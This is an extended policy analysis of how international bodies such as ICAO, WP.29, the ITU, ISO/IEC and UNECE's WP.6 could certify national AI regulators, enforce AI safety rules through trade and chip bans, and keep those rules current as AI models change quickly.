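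Kyrgyzstan took almost 20 years to get its airlines off the EU's ban list. In September 2006 European experts found that the country's aviation authority could not enforce international safety standards. Most of the airlines they inspected held Kyrgyz certificates but did their main business elsewhere, presumably because the certificates were easy to get. The EU banned every Kyrgyz airline the following month. In 2016 an audit led ICAO to raise a significant safety concern, and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States came to train the authority's staff. ICAO later lifted the concern, but the EU kept its ban.

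The last stage was much faster. The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026) reports that Kyrgyzstan revised its aviation law. It also reassessed every airline between December 2025 and February 2026, which cut the number of valid certificates from 21 to 8. A European team visited in March, and by May the authority had dealt with 19 of the team's 23 observations. The EU lifted the ban in June, although it still found weaknesses in staff training and document control. Kyrgyzstan has to keep reporting to the EU, and European inspectors will prioritize its aircraft for spot checks. The state airports company was already buying two Airbus aircraft for flights to Germany, so Kyrgyzstan had a commercial reason to get the ban lifted.

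A ban puts much less pressure on a government when its country's airlines have little business to lose. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were on the first list in 2006 and are still there. The total number of banned airlines also rose from 129 in December 2024 (European Commission, *EU updates Air Safety List*, 2024) to 154 in June 2026. The list has protected European passengers, but it has not made these four governments supervise their airlines properly.

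### Radio and vehicles

The ITU relies mostly on each country's wish to protect its own radio services. When interference occurs, the affected government contacts the one responsible for the transmitter. If that fails, it can take the case to the Radio Regulations Board, whose 12 elected experts can investigate and ask a government to stop the interference but cannot impose fines.

This works when interference comes from accidents or poor planning, but not when a government wants it. In 2024 several European countries complained that their satellites were being disrupted, apparently by transmitters in Russia, and the board could do little more than urge Russia to end it. The board has also struggled with services that cross borders. It found that Starlink, the American satellite internet service, was operating in Iran without Iran's permission, and asked the United States and Norway, which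 were responsible for the satellites' registration, to act, but Iranians went on using it. A government trying to keep out a foreign AI service might have similar trouble, whether for safety or censorship.

WP.29 relies on market access and has no programme like ICAO's for auditing the authorities that issue approvals. Other countries learn that an authority is careless mainly when a product it approved turns out to be faulty, which could be too late for AI.

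### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying the aviation model to AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify each country's regulatory system, checking whether the country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. The national regulator would then oversee the companies.

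Members would have to ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting AI inputs to it, especially specialized chips. A country that did not have these bans in its law could lose its own certificate. Governments normally hope that others will bear the cost of punishing an offender, but here a government that wanted to avoid enforcing the bans would have to change its law and risk its own access to the other members' markets.

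The suggested standards include licences for training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, for the companies that carry them out, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The training threshold is out of date, since the one in California's and New York's laws is a hundred times higher. A small country without specialists could ask the organization to monitor companies for it, while keeping the power to punish them. A country with leading developers would do its own monitoring, which would keep the developers' technical secrets from foreign inspectors.

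Besides ICAO, Trager and colleagues cite the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force. The maritime organization audits governments, and its audits help ports decide which ships to inspect or detain. The task force publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. By 2022, 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but Trager and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. They also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that agreements enforced through trade and finance did better.

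### A country that fails

Suppose a country with two AI developers has copied the organization's model law word for word. Inspectors pick five past training runs and ask for the regulator's files on them. The regulator has files for only two, and one shows that the developer started training before it applied for a licence and that the regulator did not object. The country passes on its legislation but fails on enforcement, much as many countries have in ICAO's audits.

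After a grace period of, say, six months, the other members apply their bans. Foreign banks that use the first developer's model to answer customers have to find another supplier. A parts maker that built the same model into a parking camera must replace it and test the camera again. The data centres cannot buy new chips, but their existing chips keep working, so this penalty may take two or three years to have much effect.

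The second developer loses its foreign customers even though it followed every rule. It could satisfy the import rule by training its next model in a certified country. The government would then lose jobs and tax revenue, which would put more pressure on it. But because companies could move their training this way, the organization would have to check where they really train their models, as the EU had to check where Kyrgyz airlines really operated.

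The government might now pay the organization to monitor both developers, give its regulator the power to halt a training run, and fine the first developer. Inspectors would return, follow a new licence application from start to finish, and restore the certificate if the regulator handled it properly. But if the country sold little AI abroad and needed few foreign chips, it might put up with the bans, as some governments have put up with the EU's list for 20 years.

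### Finding the AI in a product

An inspector can identify an aircraft by the registration on its tail, but may not be able to tell which AI model is inside a parking camera by looking at it. One proposal draws on timber certification, in which auditors follow wood from the forest to the shop, and on techniques for marking digital files and showing they haven't been tampered with. This could work for a model inside a product, because the manufacturer could declare the file's hash and an inspector could check it.

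The ban would work much less well for AI used only to design or make a product. If an engineer used an uncertified model to design the camera's plastic housing, the housing would contain no trace of it, but the ban, read literally, would still cover the camera. If the camera has 200 suppliers and each correctly reports its use of AI 98 percent of the time, the chance that all 200 reports are right is under 2 percent (0.98^200). Customs officers would have to ignore most violations or stop an enormous amount of trade. Members would do better to limit the ban to products that contain a model or depend on one to work, even though this would weaken the penalty.

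Many AI products never pass through customs because customers use models on foreign servers. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than goods and expect export controls to evolve, but they do not explain how. Governments still have some power over companies that want to operate openly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month, until it had made changes. Banks and hospitals would probably obey a ban too, since regulators can fine them, but criminals would not, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

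### Trade law and retaliation

The paper argues that world trade law would probably allow the bans. The main treaties on goods and services permit measures that are necessary to protect life and health, as long as they are not disguised protectionism. A WTO panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also gives some protection to rules based on an agreed international standard.

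The weak point in justifying such a ban is whether a milder measure would be enough. In the example, the careful developer could ask why members did not inspect its model instead of banning everything from its country. The members would have to answer that they cannot inspect every foreign developer and need a reliable local regulator. That answer is reasonable for a country with 50 developers, but less so for one with two.

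The authors also rely on the treaties' exceptions for essential security interests. WTO panels have since read the exception for goods more narrowly than the authors' argument implies. In December 2022 they rejected the American argument that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium, because there was no war or comparable emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which was no longer functioning, and kept the tariffs. A member of the AI organization could do the same, so retaliation might deter it more than a legal defeat would.

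Retaliation is a serious problem if the uncertified country is the United States or China. Suppose a member sells 60 percent of its technology exports to the United States and 40 percent to other members. Enforcing a ban on American AI would put the 60 percent at risk, while refusing would risk only the 40 percent, so the member would probably leave the agreement. Trager and colleagues recognize that the exit of one key market could set off others and leave only a weaker, voluntary version of the agreement, or nothing. They suggest reserving board seats for countries with advanced AI industries to give them a reason to stay. In a shorter piece, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say that a few major players could start without waiting for a wide consensus, but that helps only if the leading AI powers are among them.

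Governments have not set up the proposed organization, but events since 2023 have tested the idea of using chips as a sanction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced American chips. The groups depended mostly on alliances and the risk that chips would reach China, not on how well a country supervised its AI developers. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which many electronics and car makers need, and suspended them within weeks as part of a truce in which the United States also made concessions. So a government can restrict chips quickly, but it can also lift the restriction in exchange for concessions, and a safety certificate would be worth little if the United States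 were willing to negotiate over it in the same way.

### AI that a state keeps for itself

The proposal leaves out AI that a state builds for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. The Chicago Convention similarly does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft. Trager and colleagues defend the exclusion on the grounds that private companies do most frontier development, arms control is slow, and methods that work on civilian AI could later help with military AI.

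That was a sensible place to start, but the exception could become a loophole. A government could hire a developer to train a model for its intelligence service and later let the company adapt it for sale. The model would need a licence only when the company adapted it for sale, after the riskiest part of its development. An import ban also has no effect on a model that never leaves the country. A chip ban might slow such a project, but not in a country that makes its own advanced chips. The organization could at least require a licence for any civilian data centre that trains the model, and a full review before the model enters commercial use.

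### Starting with the audits

The audits could begin without the trade bans. Few countries are home to frontier developers, so inspectors could visit every one of those countries each year, which ICAO cannot do with 193 members. Inspectors should spend most of their time checking what each country's regulator has done, such as the training runs it inspected and the faults it made developers correct, because governments find it much easier to score well on laws than on enforcement. Members could add a penalty later, beginning by banning companies from buying AI services from a country that failed two audits.

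The United States and China both accept ICAO's audits of their aviation authorities. They would be warier of an AI audit because a regulator's files on frontier models would contain secrets. Inspectors might therefore have to read the files on the regulator's premises and publish only the score and the general reasons for it.

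## Keeping the rules up to date

A forum for AI safety would have to revise its rules often, because tests designed for models that developers replaced two years ago can fail to protect anyone, even when the regulator enforcing them passes every audit. Existing forums differ widely in how fast they revise their rules.

A new rule goes through four stages. Governments agree to start work, experts draft a text for the vote, the text waits to enter into force, and each country applies it. The table shows how long each stage took for five rules. The last rule comes from 3GPP, an industry partnership in which engineers write the standards for mobile networks.

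| Rule | Agreeing to start | Drafting, up to the vote | Vote to entry into force | Application in each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving (UN Regulation No. 185) | About 2015 to March 2024 | 27 months, to June 2026 | 7 months, to January 2027 | Automatic for 1958 parties that do not opt out |
| Automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h (UN Regulation No. 157) | September 2020 to early 2021 | About 16 months, to June 2022 | 6 months, to January 2023 | Automatic, but traffic law may forbid use |
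| Tracking airliners every 15 minutes (ICAO) | March to May 2014 | 18 months, to November 2015 | 36 months, to November 2018 | Same date, unless a state declares a difference |
| Mobile networks in the upper 6 GHz band (ITU) | Decided in November 2019 | 49 months, to December 2023 | About a year, to January 2025 | Each state chooses when to license operators |
| First full 5G standard (3GPP) | September 2015 to March 2016 | 27 months, to June 2018 | None | Companies choose; first national networks in April 2019 |

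### Regulation No. 157 and its speed limit

WP.29 can vote on rules three times a year, in March, June and November, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). WP.29 adopted Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping on 24 June 2020. The United Nations notified the parties on 22 July, and six months later the regulation entered into force for 54 of them simultaneously.

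By then Germany had already proposed, in September 2020, raising the maximum speed to 130 km/h. The first version allowed only 60 km/h, which is useful mainly in traffic jams. Experts from ten countries and the European Commission were broadly in favour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020). Switzerland objected because it was revising its traffic rules on the assumption of 60 km/h. Japan, Canada and the United States pointed to the forum's agreed list of priorities.

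A special group hoped to finish the work by September 2021. It had to decide how far the car should stay behind the one in front, how the car should respond to a wrong-way driver, and how to keep one car's braking from causing a traffic jam behind it. France noted that replacement tyres and winter tyres can change how quickly a car stops. The text was ready in January 2022, WP.29 voted in June, and the higher speed limit took effect on 4 January 2023.

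Even small corrections took a year. The working party agreed on a first batch in September 2020 and sent it to the March 2021 session. The batch entered into force on 30 September 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. By January 2026 the United Nations had issued 11 notices of amendments to this regulation.

Carmakers were slow to use the higher limit. Mercedes-Benz received German approval for a 60 km/h system in December 2021 but did not get approval for a 95 km/h version until December 2024, almost two years after the UN rule allowed that speed.

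### Ten years of work on automated driving

In July 2015 the European Commission's *Progress Report on the 2014 Activities of the World Forum* called automated vehicles "a new challenge". According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada's representative said the World Forum (WP.29) began working on them around the same time. In June 2019 the forum adopted a framework document and assigned separate groups to work out what the systems must do, how to validate them and what data they must record.

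These groups wrote guidelines before anyone wrote a regulation. When a draft on functional requirements reached WP.29 in March 2022, the European Commission fully supported it and was already using its concepts for EU law. The United States thought the draft was not mature enough to be an official document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). The EU adopted its own rules for fully automated vehicles in August 2022. The group that drafted the UN rules did not hold its first leadership meeting until March 2024.

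UN officials predicted in June 2024 that the rules could be ready by mid-2026, and the work kept to that schedule. They also said that fully autonomous cars were still years away from the streets, according to The Star's *UN* (2024). But by the end of 2025, private companies in China and the United States had 8,000 robotaxis in more than two dozen large cities, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

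UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the working party's secretary said January 2027, which fits the treaty's objection period. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the expert group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. If the steps after drafting take as long as they did this time, the last of these amendments will take effect around the beginning of 2030.

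### Ninety regulations that assumed a driver

The new regulation alone was not enough to let a driverless car onto the market, because older UN Regulations on mirrors, speedometers and steering were written for cars with a driver behind the wheel. A car with an approved automated driving system might still have failed them because it had no steering wheel to test.

In March 2022 the carmakers' association OICA suggested a review, and WP.29 gave its working parties a year to screen their regulations. By June 2026 they had submitted 92 proposed amendments to 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). WP.29 had reaffirmed the June 2026 deadline in November 2025 and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, was willing to let individual governments submit texts directly if necessary to meet it. Some work remains, including on crash protection for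 new types of vehicle and the lamps that would show other road users that a car is driving itself.

An AI safety rule would require a similar review of existing laws that assume a person makes the decision, as many rules on lending and medicine do. A forum could save years by starting that review at the same time as work on the main rule. WP.29 started its review two years before it began drafting Regulation No. 185, and still needed every meeting until the vote to finish it.

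### Aircraft and radio

ICAO normally takes about two years to turn a proposal into a standard. It moved slightly faster after Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014. Governments agreed in May that airlines should track their aircraft, and in November 2015 ICAO's Council adopted a standard requiring airlines to know the position of a large airliner over the ocean at least every 15 minutes. Airlines then had three years to prepare. A related standard, which requires new aircraft in distress to transmit their position automatically every minute, was delayed from 2021 to 2025.

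ICAO can also act within weeks. Its detailed rules on dangerous cargo are in a separate document, the Technical Instructions, which the Council can change without the usual consultation of all 193 members. On 22 February 2016 the Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, with effect from 1 April.

The Radio Regulations change more slowly, because each world conference sets the agenda for the next one, three or four years later. The 2019 conference put the upper 6 GHz band on the agenda, the 2023 conference decided on it, and the decision took effect in January 2025. After the loss of Flight 370, governments added satellite tracking of aircraft to the 2015 agenda only a year before the conference. The conference reserved a frequency for it, but the revised regulations did not take effect until January 2017.

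The ITU can approve its voluntary Recommendations much faster. Since 2001, most technical ones have gone through a short procedure with a four-week comment period. If nobody raises a substantial problem, a Recommendation can be final about two months after the experts agree on a draft. Recommendations with regulatory or policy implications must go through a slower procedure, in which the ITU consults governments.

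3GPP approves corrections at meetings every three months and issues a large new set of standards, called a release, about every two years. It completed Release 16 in July 2020, Release 17 in mid-2022 and Release 18 in June 2024. If a feature is not ready, 3GPP can move it to the next release instead of delaying the rest. Companies accept this pace because their phones have to work on one another's networks, and no government has to ratify the result.

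### What happens to AI in the meantime

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a paid professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

Suppose that in October 2025 governments had finished drafting a rule for AI agents, which then failed 39 freelance projects out of 40. Under WP.29's procedures the rule would have taken effect about a year later, when the best agent could do two projects in five. A rule that took 27 months, as the higher speed limit did, would arrive in January 2028. (The index measures useful work rather than danger, but an agent that can complete a professional's project can probably also complete more of a criminal's.)

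Another way to measure the gap is to count models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If a generation lasts five months, these are the numbers that would pass during each forum's cycle:

| Forum | Fastest cycle | Model generations | Typical cycle | Model generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WP.29 | 12 months (corrections to No. 157) | 2.4 | 27 months (higher speed limit) | 5.4 |
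| ICAO | 6 weeks (battery ban) | 0.3 | 24 months | 4.8 |
| ITU Radio Regulations | 26 months (satellite tracking of aircraft) | 5.2 | 61 months (6 GHz band) | 12.2 |
| ITU Recommendations | 2 months | 0.4 | Depends on drafting | – |
| 3GPP | 3 months (a correction) | 0.6 | 24 months (a release) | 4.8 |

These figures are rough, and counting only the larger jumps between models would lower them. The figures for the battery ban and the ITU Recommendations also leave out the time experts spent preparing those decisions. Still, each forum usually needs at least about five model generations to write a substantial new rule.

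### Procedure, disagreement and missing evidence

Three WP.29 cases show that much of the delay comes from procedure. The working party agreed on the first corrections to Regulation No. 157 in September 2020, on the higher speed limit in January 2022 and on the automated driving rules in January 2026. Each took about a year from that agreement to enter into force. The corrections were only a few clarifications, but they took about as long as the automated driving rules, an entirely new regulation, because both had to wait for a session and then for the objection period.

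The working party agreed on the corrections almost immediately, the speed limit after 16 months, and automated driving after about ten years. If WP.29 had dropped all its waiting periods, the automated driving rules would have arrived in January 2026 instead of January 2027. Most of the decade went on waiting for the technology to mature, collecting evidence and deciding what to require.

The battery ban is a more extreme example. In September 2010 a cargo aircraft carrying thousands of lithium batteries caught fire and crashed near Dubai. Governments and industry argued for years about how to respond, and in October 2015 ICAO's panel of dangerous-goods experts voted against banning battery shipments on passenger flights. The ban took effect less than six weeks after the ICAO Council approved it.

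How much a faster vote would speed up AI safety rules depends on the risk. Laboratories can already test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, so a year of waiting would be a large and avoidable part of the delay. But nobody has a reliable test for whether a model hides its aims, so rules on that risk would still be held up even if the vote were faster.

Slow rulemaking would also do a different kind of harm in AI than it does for vehicles. When a country requires approval before sale, it can keep a new type of car off the road until the rules are ready, so the delay mainly affects products. Developers can release AI models in most places without any approval, and a slow forum would mainly leave people unprotected for longer. Governments could reverse this by requiring developers to get permission for models above some level of capability until a rule exists, but the forum's delays would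 then burden developers.

Even after a new version of a rule enters into force, a transition period can delay its effect. In November 2026, experts on automatic emergency braking agreed on a timetable for night-time tests of whether cars stop for pedestrians. The new version of the rule would enter into force in September 2028, with a transition until 2030 or 2031. Carmakers need this time because they sell the same model for years. AI developers replace their models so often that a transition of a few months should be enough.

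National lawmaking can take even longer, as it has for the American pedestrian rule. In 2015 the European Commission judged that only the EU and Russia, out of 33 parties to the 1998 Agreement, consistently put global technical regulations into law and reported it on time. It attributed the others' delays to factors including small staffs, long domestic procedures and research that governments realized they needed only when they tried to adopt a rule. The Commission was partly judging itself, but these reasons are plausible, and a small country's AI regulator would probably face all of them. Governments could shorten this stage by passing a law that refers to the forum's latest text, but their parliaments would then be accepting future rules they had not read.

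### Writing rules that age slowly

A rule that specifies a result needs fewer amendments than one that specifies a design. The UN Regulation on filament lamps specifies each type of bulb, so a new bulb needs an amendment. According to the European Commission's 2015 report, the current version of that regulation had 43 supplements by the end of 2014. The regulation on speedometers, which is about the same age, had five. The 1958 Agreement calls for requirements based on performance rather than design "wherever appropriate".

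Rules that set a general outcome leave developers less certain whether they comply. A developer can easily check whether it ran a listed test 3,000 times, but it can't be sure an authority will agree that its model gives criminals "no significant help". Disputes like the one over the careful human driver would arise with every new model.

Guidance can fill part of that gap without the treaty vote and the six-month objection period. WP.29 is developing guidance for automated driving, but not very quickly. A workshop that ended on 1 May 2026 worked on the draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Adoption is planned for March 2027, ten months later, because guidance has to wait for the same meetings as WP.29's other work. An AI forum could publish guidance online and revise it every month. But guidance isn't binding,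 so developers could ignore it and authorities could depart from it. If authorities treated it as binding anyway, governments would be subject to a rule they never voted for.

### Exemptions for new technology

The 1958 Agreement has a quicker route for a new product that an old rule blocks. Suppose a carmaker replaces its mirrors with cameras while the regulation still requires glass mirrors. Under Schedule 7 of the Agreement, a country that applies the regulation can provisionally approve the car for its own territory. Other countries may accept this approval but do not have to.

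To make the exemption international, the country sends the treaty's committee a file with test results that show the car is at least as safe as one with mirrors. If the file arrives at least three months before the next session, the committee considers it then and can authorize the exemption by a four-fifths vote. The parties that apply the regulation then have one month to object, and the exemption fails if more than a fifth of them do. If the committee decides at the first session where it considers the file, the process takes about four to nine months, depending on when the file arrives.

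The exemption is also meant to lead to a better rule. The country must either propose an amendment to the regulation by the working party's next session or withdraw the exemption. This condition is sensible because without it a forum could accumulate dozens of exceptions to an obsolete rule. The EU has a separate exemption procedure, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the exemption procedure for the EU approval of automated vehicles* (2019) explained how countries could use it for automated driving before the EU had specific rules.

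Exemptions give a manufacturer less certainty, because individual countries can refuse to accept one even after the committee authorizes it. They would also suit AI poorly. Any time limit the committee sets must be at least 36 months, which is about seven model generations. More importantly, the procedure helps safe products that fail an outdated test, but an AI regulator should worry more about dangerous models that pass one.

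An AI treaty would therefore need the same procedure in reverse. If one authority found a danger that the common tests missed, it could immediately require an extra test in its own territory and send the evidence to the others. They would have, say, 30 days to decide whether to add it to the common tests. Developers could no longer be sure that passing the current tests is enough, so the authority should have to drop its extra test if most of the others rejected the evidence.

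### A faster track for technical annexes

ICAO could ban the batteries quickly because its main rules require states to follow the Technical Instructions, which the Council can amend on its own. WP.29 has no equivalent, since amending an annex to a UN Regulation takes the same vote and the same six months as amending the rest of the text. Creating a faster track would mean amending the 1958 Agreement, which any single party can block. The last revision of that treaty took more than seven years, from March 2010, when WP.29 set up a group to prepare it, to September 2017. Provisions for amending AI annexes quickly should therefore be in the treaty from the beginning.

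Such an annex could list the test tasks, the tools that the model may use and the number of attempts. A committee of government testing institutes could change it with 30 days' notice unless more than a fifth of the members objected. The drawback is that the rules could become stricter without any government voting for the change. For example, if the committee chose harder questions about hacking, more models would show dangerous skills and more developers would face restrictions. A government that overlooked the notice could also become bound by a new rule without having reviewed it.

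The ITU keeps anything with policy implications out of its fast procedure. An AI treaty could similarly let the committee replace the tests while leaving governments to decide how much danger is acceptable. The committee could run the old and new tests on the same older models and adjust the scoring until the results matched. This would not work perfectly, since a new test may reveal an ability that the old one missed, but governments could at least see whether the committee had made the rule stricter.

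### Expiry dates

Governments could also make a rule lapse after two years unless they vote to renew it. This would force them to review the rule and would stop a useless test from surviving only because nobody had time to remove it. But it would also give a lot of power to governments that want no rule at all. If renewal needed four-fifths of 64 votes, 13 governments could end a safety rule by voting against it. Developers might put off expensive preparations in the hope that the rule would lapse.

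It would be safer to put expiry dates on individual numbers and to say in advance what replaces them. For the first two years, a rule might apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The threshold would then halve every year unless governments voted to keep it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold covers fewer dangerous models over time. If governments deadlocked, the rule would become stricter on a schedule that developers knew from the start. But if the threshold fell faster than the technology improved, small developers would have to pay for unnecessary tests of harmless models until four-fifths of governments agreed to stop the reductions.

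## Choosing an existing body or creating a new one

An organization has to run the votes, audits and monthly changes to test annexes. States could put an existing body in charge of AI safety rules or create a new one. The candidates differ most in whether they can bind governments and whether they have any expertise in advanced AI.

| Possible host | Who takes part | Power to bind | Expertise | AI work by late 2026 |
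|---|---|---|---|---|
| WP.29 | Any UN member state | Yes, through its treaties | Vehicles | Two versions of the automated driving rules |
| WP.6, another UNECE group | Any UN member state | No | Product regulation in general | A voluntary arrangement for products containing AI |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies | No | AI engineering and management | Standards on terms, risk and management |
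| ITU | 194 states | On radio and telecommunications, not AI | Networks and radio | More than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in progress |
| Network of government AI institutes | Ten members, without China | No | Testing advanced models | Three joint testing exercises |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN member states | No | AI research and its effects | First Dialogue in July 2026 |
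| A new organization | States that ratify its treaty | Whatever the treaty grants | Would have to recruit | None |

### Bodies that regulate one sector

A sector body can act soonest because its members already regulate the product, as WP.29's members did with cars. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published ten principles for developing devices with machine learning in January 2025. The International Maritime Organization planned a voluntary code for ships that can sail without a crew, followed by a mandatory one in 2032. The EU's AI Act similarly leaves cars and aircraft largely to the laws that already cover them.

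Even these bodies find AI in general harder to address than a particular use of it. WP.29's informal group on AI needed a one-year extension to prepare its reference document, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A vehicle regulator also has no authority over a developer that fails to protect its model's weights, even if the model is widely used in cars.

### WP.6's arrangement for products with AI inside

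The closest thing to a general product rule for AI comes from WP.6, a UNECE working party for officials who deal with product regulation and standards. In August 2024 it adopted a "common regulatory arrangement" for products and services with embedded AI. Markus Krebsz, who wrote the arrangement, is an honorary professor at the University of Stirling, which gives toys, civilian drones, diagnostic tools and smart speakers as examples of what it covers. The arrangement also covers generative AI that customers use online, but excludes autonomous road vehicles and weapons.

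UNECE's *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024) contains the full text. A toy bear that uses a language model on a remote server to answer children's questions would go through it roughly as follows.

The regulator first decides what it wants to prevent and how much risk it will tolerate, since the arrangement accepts that zero risk is impossible. It might want to stop the bear from giving dangerous advice, distressing a child or leaking recordings. It then puts the bear in one of three risk classes. High-risk products could directly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, limited-risk ones "could impact safety issues", and low-risk ones do not use personal data or influence people. The bear records children's voices, so it isn't low-risk, but one regulator could reasonably call it limited-risk and another high-risk.

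The bear's risk class determines how its maker shows that it complies. A limited-risk product needs a declaration from its supplier, and a low-risk one needs at most that. For a high-risk product, governments would consider requiring an independent assessment. The assessor lists the possible hazards and the situations the bear might face, identifies which hazards could arise in each situation, and estimates how severe and frequent they would be. The assessor then tests the most likely and most dangerous combinations, such as a child asking whether the tablets in the bathroom are sweets, and judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

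A government agency that adopts the arrangement signals that it will accept such third-party assessments of a product's AI, even from countries with which it has no mutual recognition agreement. It could still check for itself whether the bear's eyes come off and pose a choking hazard. The maker can change the AI model after the bear goes on sale, so the arrangement calls for regular independent audits. Authorities should withdraw a bear that no longer complies and, in critical cases, alert other countries.

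This outline is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part, setting the audit criteria, to later work. According to the arrangement, no standard can describe an AI system well enough for compliance to prove it safe, yet the arrangement's audits are supposed to use criteria with only two results, compliant and non-compliant. The arrangement contains no such criteria for the bear or any other product. UNECE planned projects to develop them for medical devices, electrical appliances and toys.

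The arrangement is voluntary. An agency joins by signing a declaration, pledging to adopt the arrangement, propose uses for particular products and share what it learns. At first, the whole government had to commit. After WP.6's session in September 2025, its secretary, Lance Thompson, told experts that a single agency could now sign for itself and strongly encouraged them to look into it. There is no public sign that any agency had signed for itself by late 2026. WP.6 has cut its official subgroups from four to two and will meet only every two years, next in 2027. At the recent pace, almost five generations of AI models would be released between sessions.

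A toymaker has little reason to press governments to sign the declaration because it guarantees no market, whereas a UN vehicle approval gives a carmaker access to dozens. WP.6 could still be useful for ordinary products if a few large importing countries signed together and agreed on criteria for one such product. It was not designed for the most serious risks. The University of Stirling reported that Krebsz himself has encouraged states to consider a binding UN treaty on AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

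### ISO, IEC and the ITU

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, which first met in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, some of them private, so it cannot make commitments on behalf of governments. But it is one of the few places where American and Chinese experts write AI documents together. In 2024 its chair was American and the head of one of its working groups was Chinese, according to its parent committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

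The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how organizations should manage their AI systems. The committee approved the project in October 2020, and the standard appeared 38 months later, in December 2023. In April 2026 Singapore proposed what Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls the first international standard for testing generative AI. It would cover benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. If it takes as long as ISO/IEC 42001 did, it will be ready in June 2029.

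The ITU has the broadest membership of any existing technical body, and governments vote in it. But most of the AI work listed in its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) is on subjects like network management, speech quality and image compression. The work most relevant to AI safety is new and covers security threats from AI agents and how to establish an agent's identity. The ITU counted just over 40 staff who actively look after its AI activities, and it has asked for more money to continue them.

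*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the 179 governments at the ITU's four-yearly conference in Doha in November 2026 agreed to promote "secure and interoperable" AI and to support international standards. None of the priorities it lists would have the ITU regulate AI models. Governments were already divided over how involved the ITU should be in internet matters. Some wanted to renegotiate its telecommunications treaty, while others wanted to stop reviewing it. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the closing announcement did not explain the outcome of this dispute. A proposal to give the ITU authority over frontier AI would probably restart the same argument.

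The three organizations also work together. Their database lists more than 870 AI standards and related publications (ITU, *AI Standards Exchange Database*). In December 2025 they issued the Seoul Statement, whose commitments include paying more attention to human rights and the social effects of technology (ANSI, *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards*, 2025). These are reasonable aims, but the statement contains no test that a regulator could use to check whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

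### Government institutes, the UN and a new organization

The network of government AI institutes has the best expertise, but it has no treaty and no procedure for adopting rules. Adding them would make it harder for the network's staff to speak freely about failed tests, which they can do now partly because nobody's market access depends on the results.

The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026, and the Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027 (Aragba-Akpore, *AI beckons to everyone everywhere*). The panel assesses evidence but does not write requirements, while the Dialogue gives every government a chance to speak. The panel could help a rule-making body decide which risks scientists understand well enough to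 regulate, though the United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026.

States could create a new organization, such as the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed or the body that China wants to host in Shanghai. It could have exactly the powers that AI safety needs, but it would take years to set up. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force, with its own inspectorate, in April 1997. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 has still not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, including the United States and China. An AI treaty with a similar condition might never take effect, but dropping the condition might leave out the countries that matter most.

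A better option would be a new AI forum within UNECE, separate from WP.29 and open to all UN members, with the institutes writing and maintaining its tests. UNECE already administers both types of vehicle treaty, and American and Chinese officials know how they work. UNECE has almost no expertise in frontier AI, so this would work only if governments sent people from their institutes and not just trade officials.

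### What happened when the EU relied on standards

The EU AI Act shows what can go wrong when lawmakers set the duty first and leave the technical detail to a standards body. Among other things, the act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but it does not specify how accurate or how robust. The European Commission asked two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that fill in the details.

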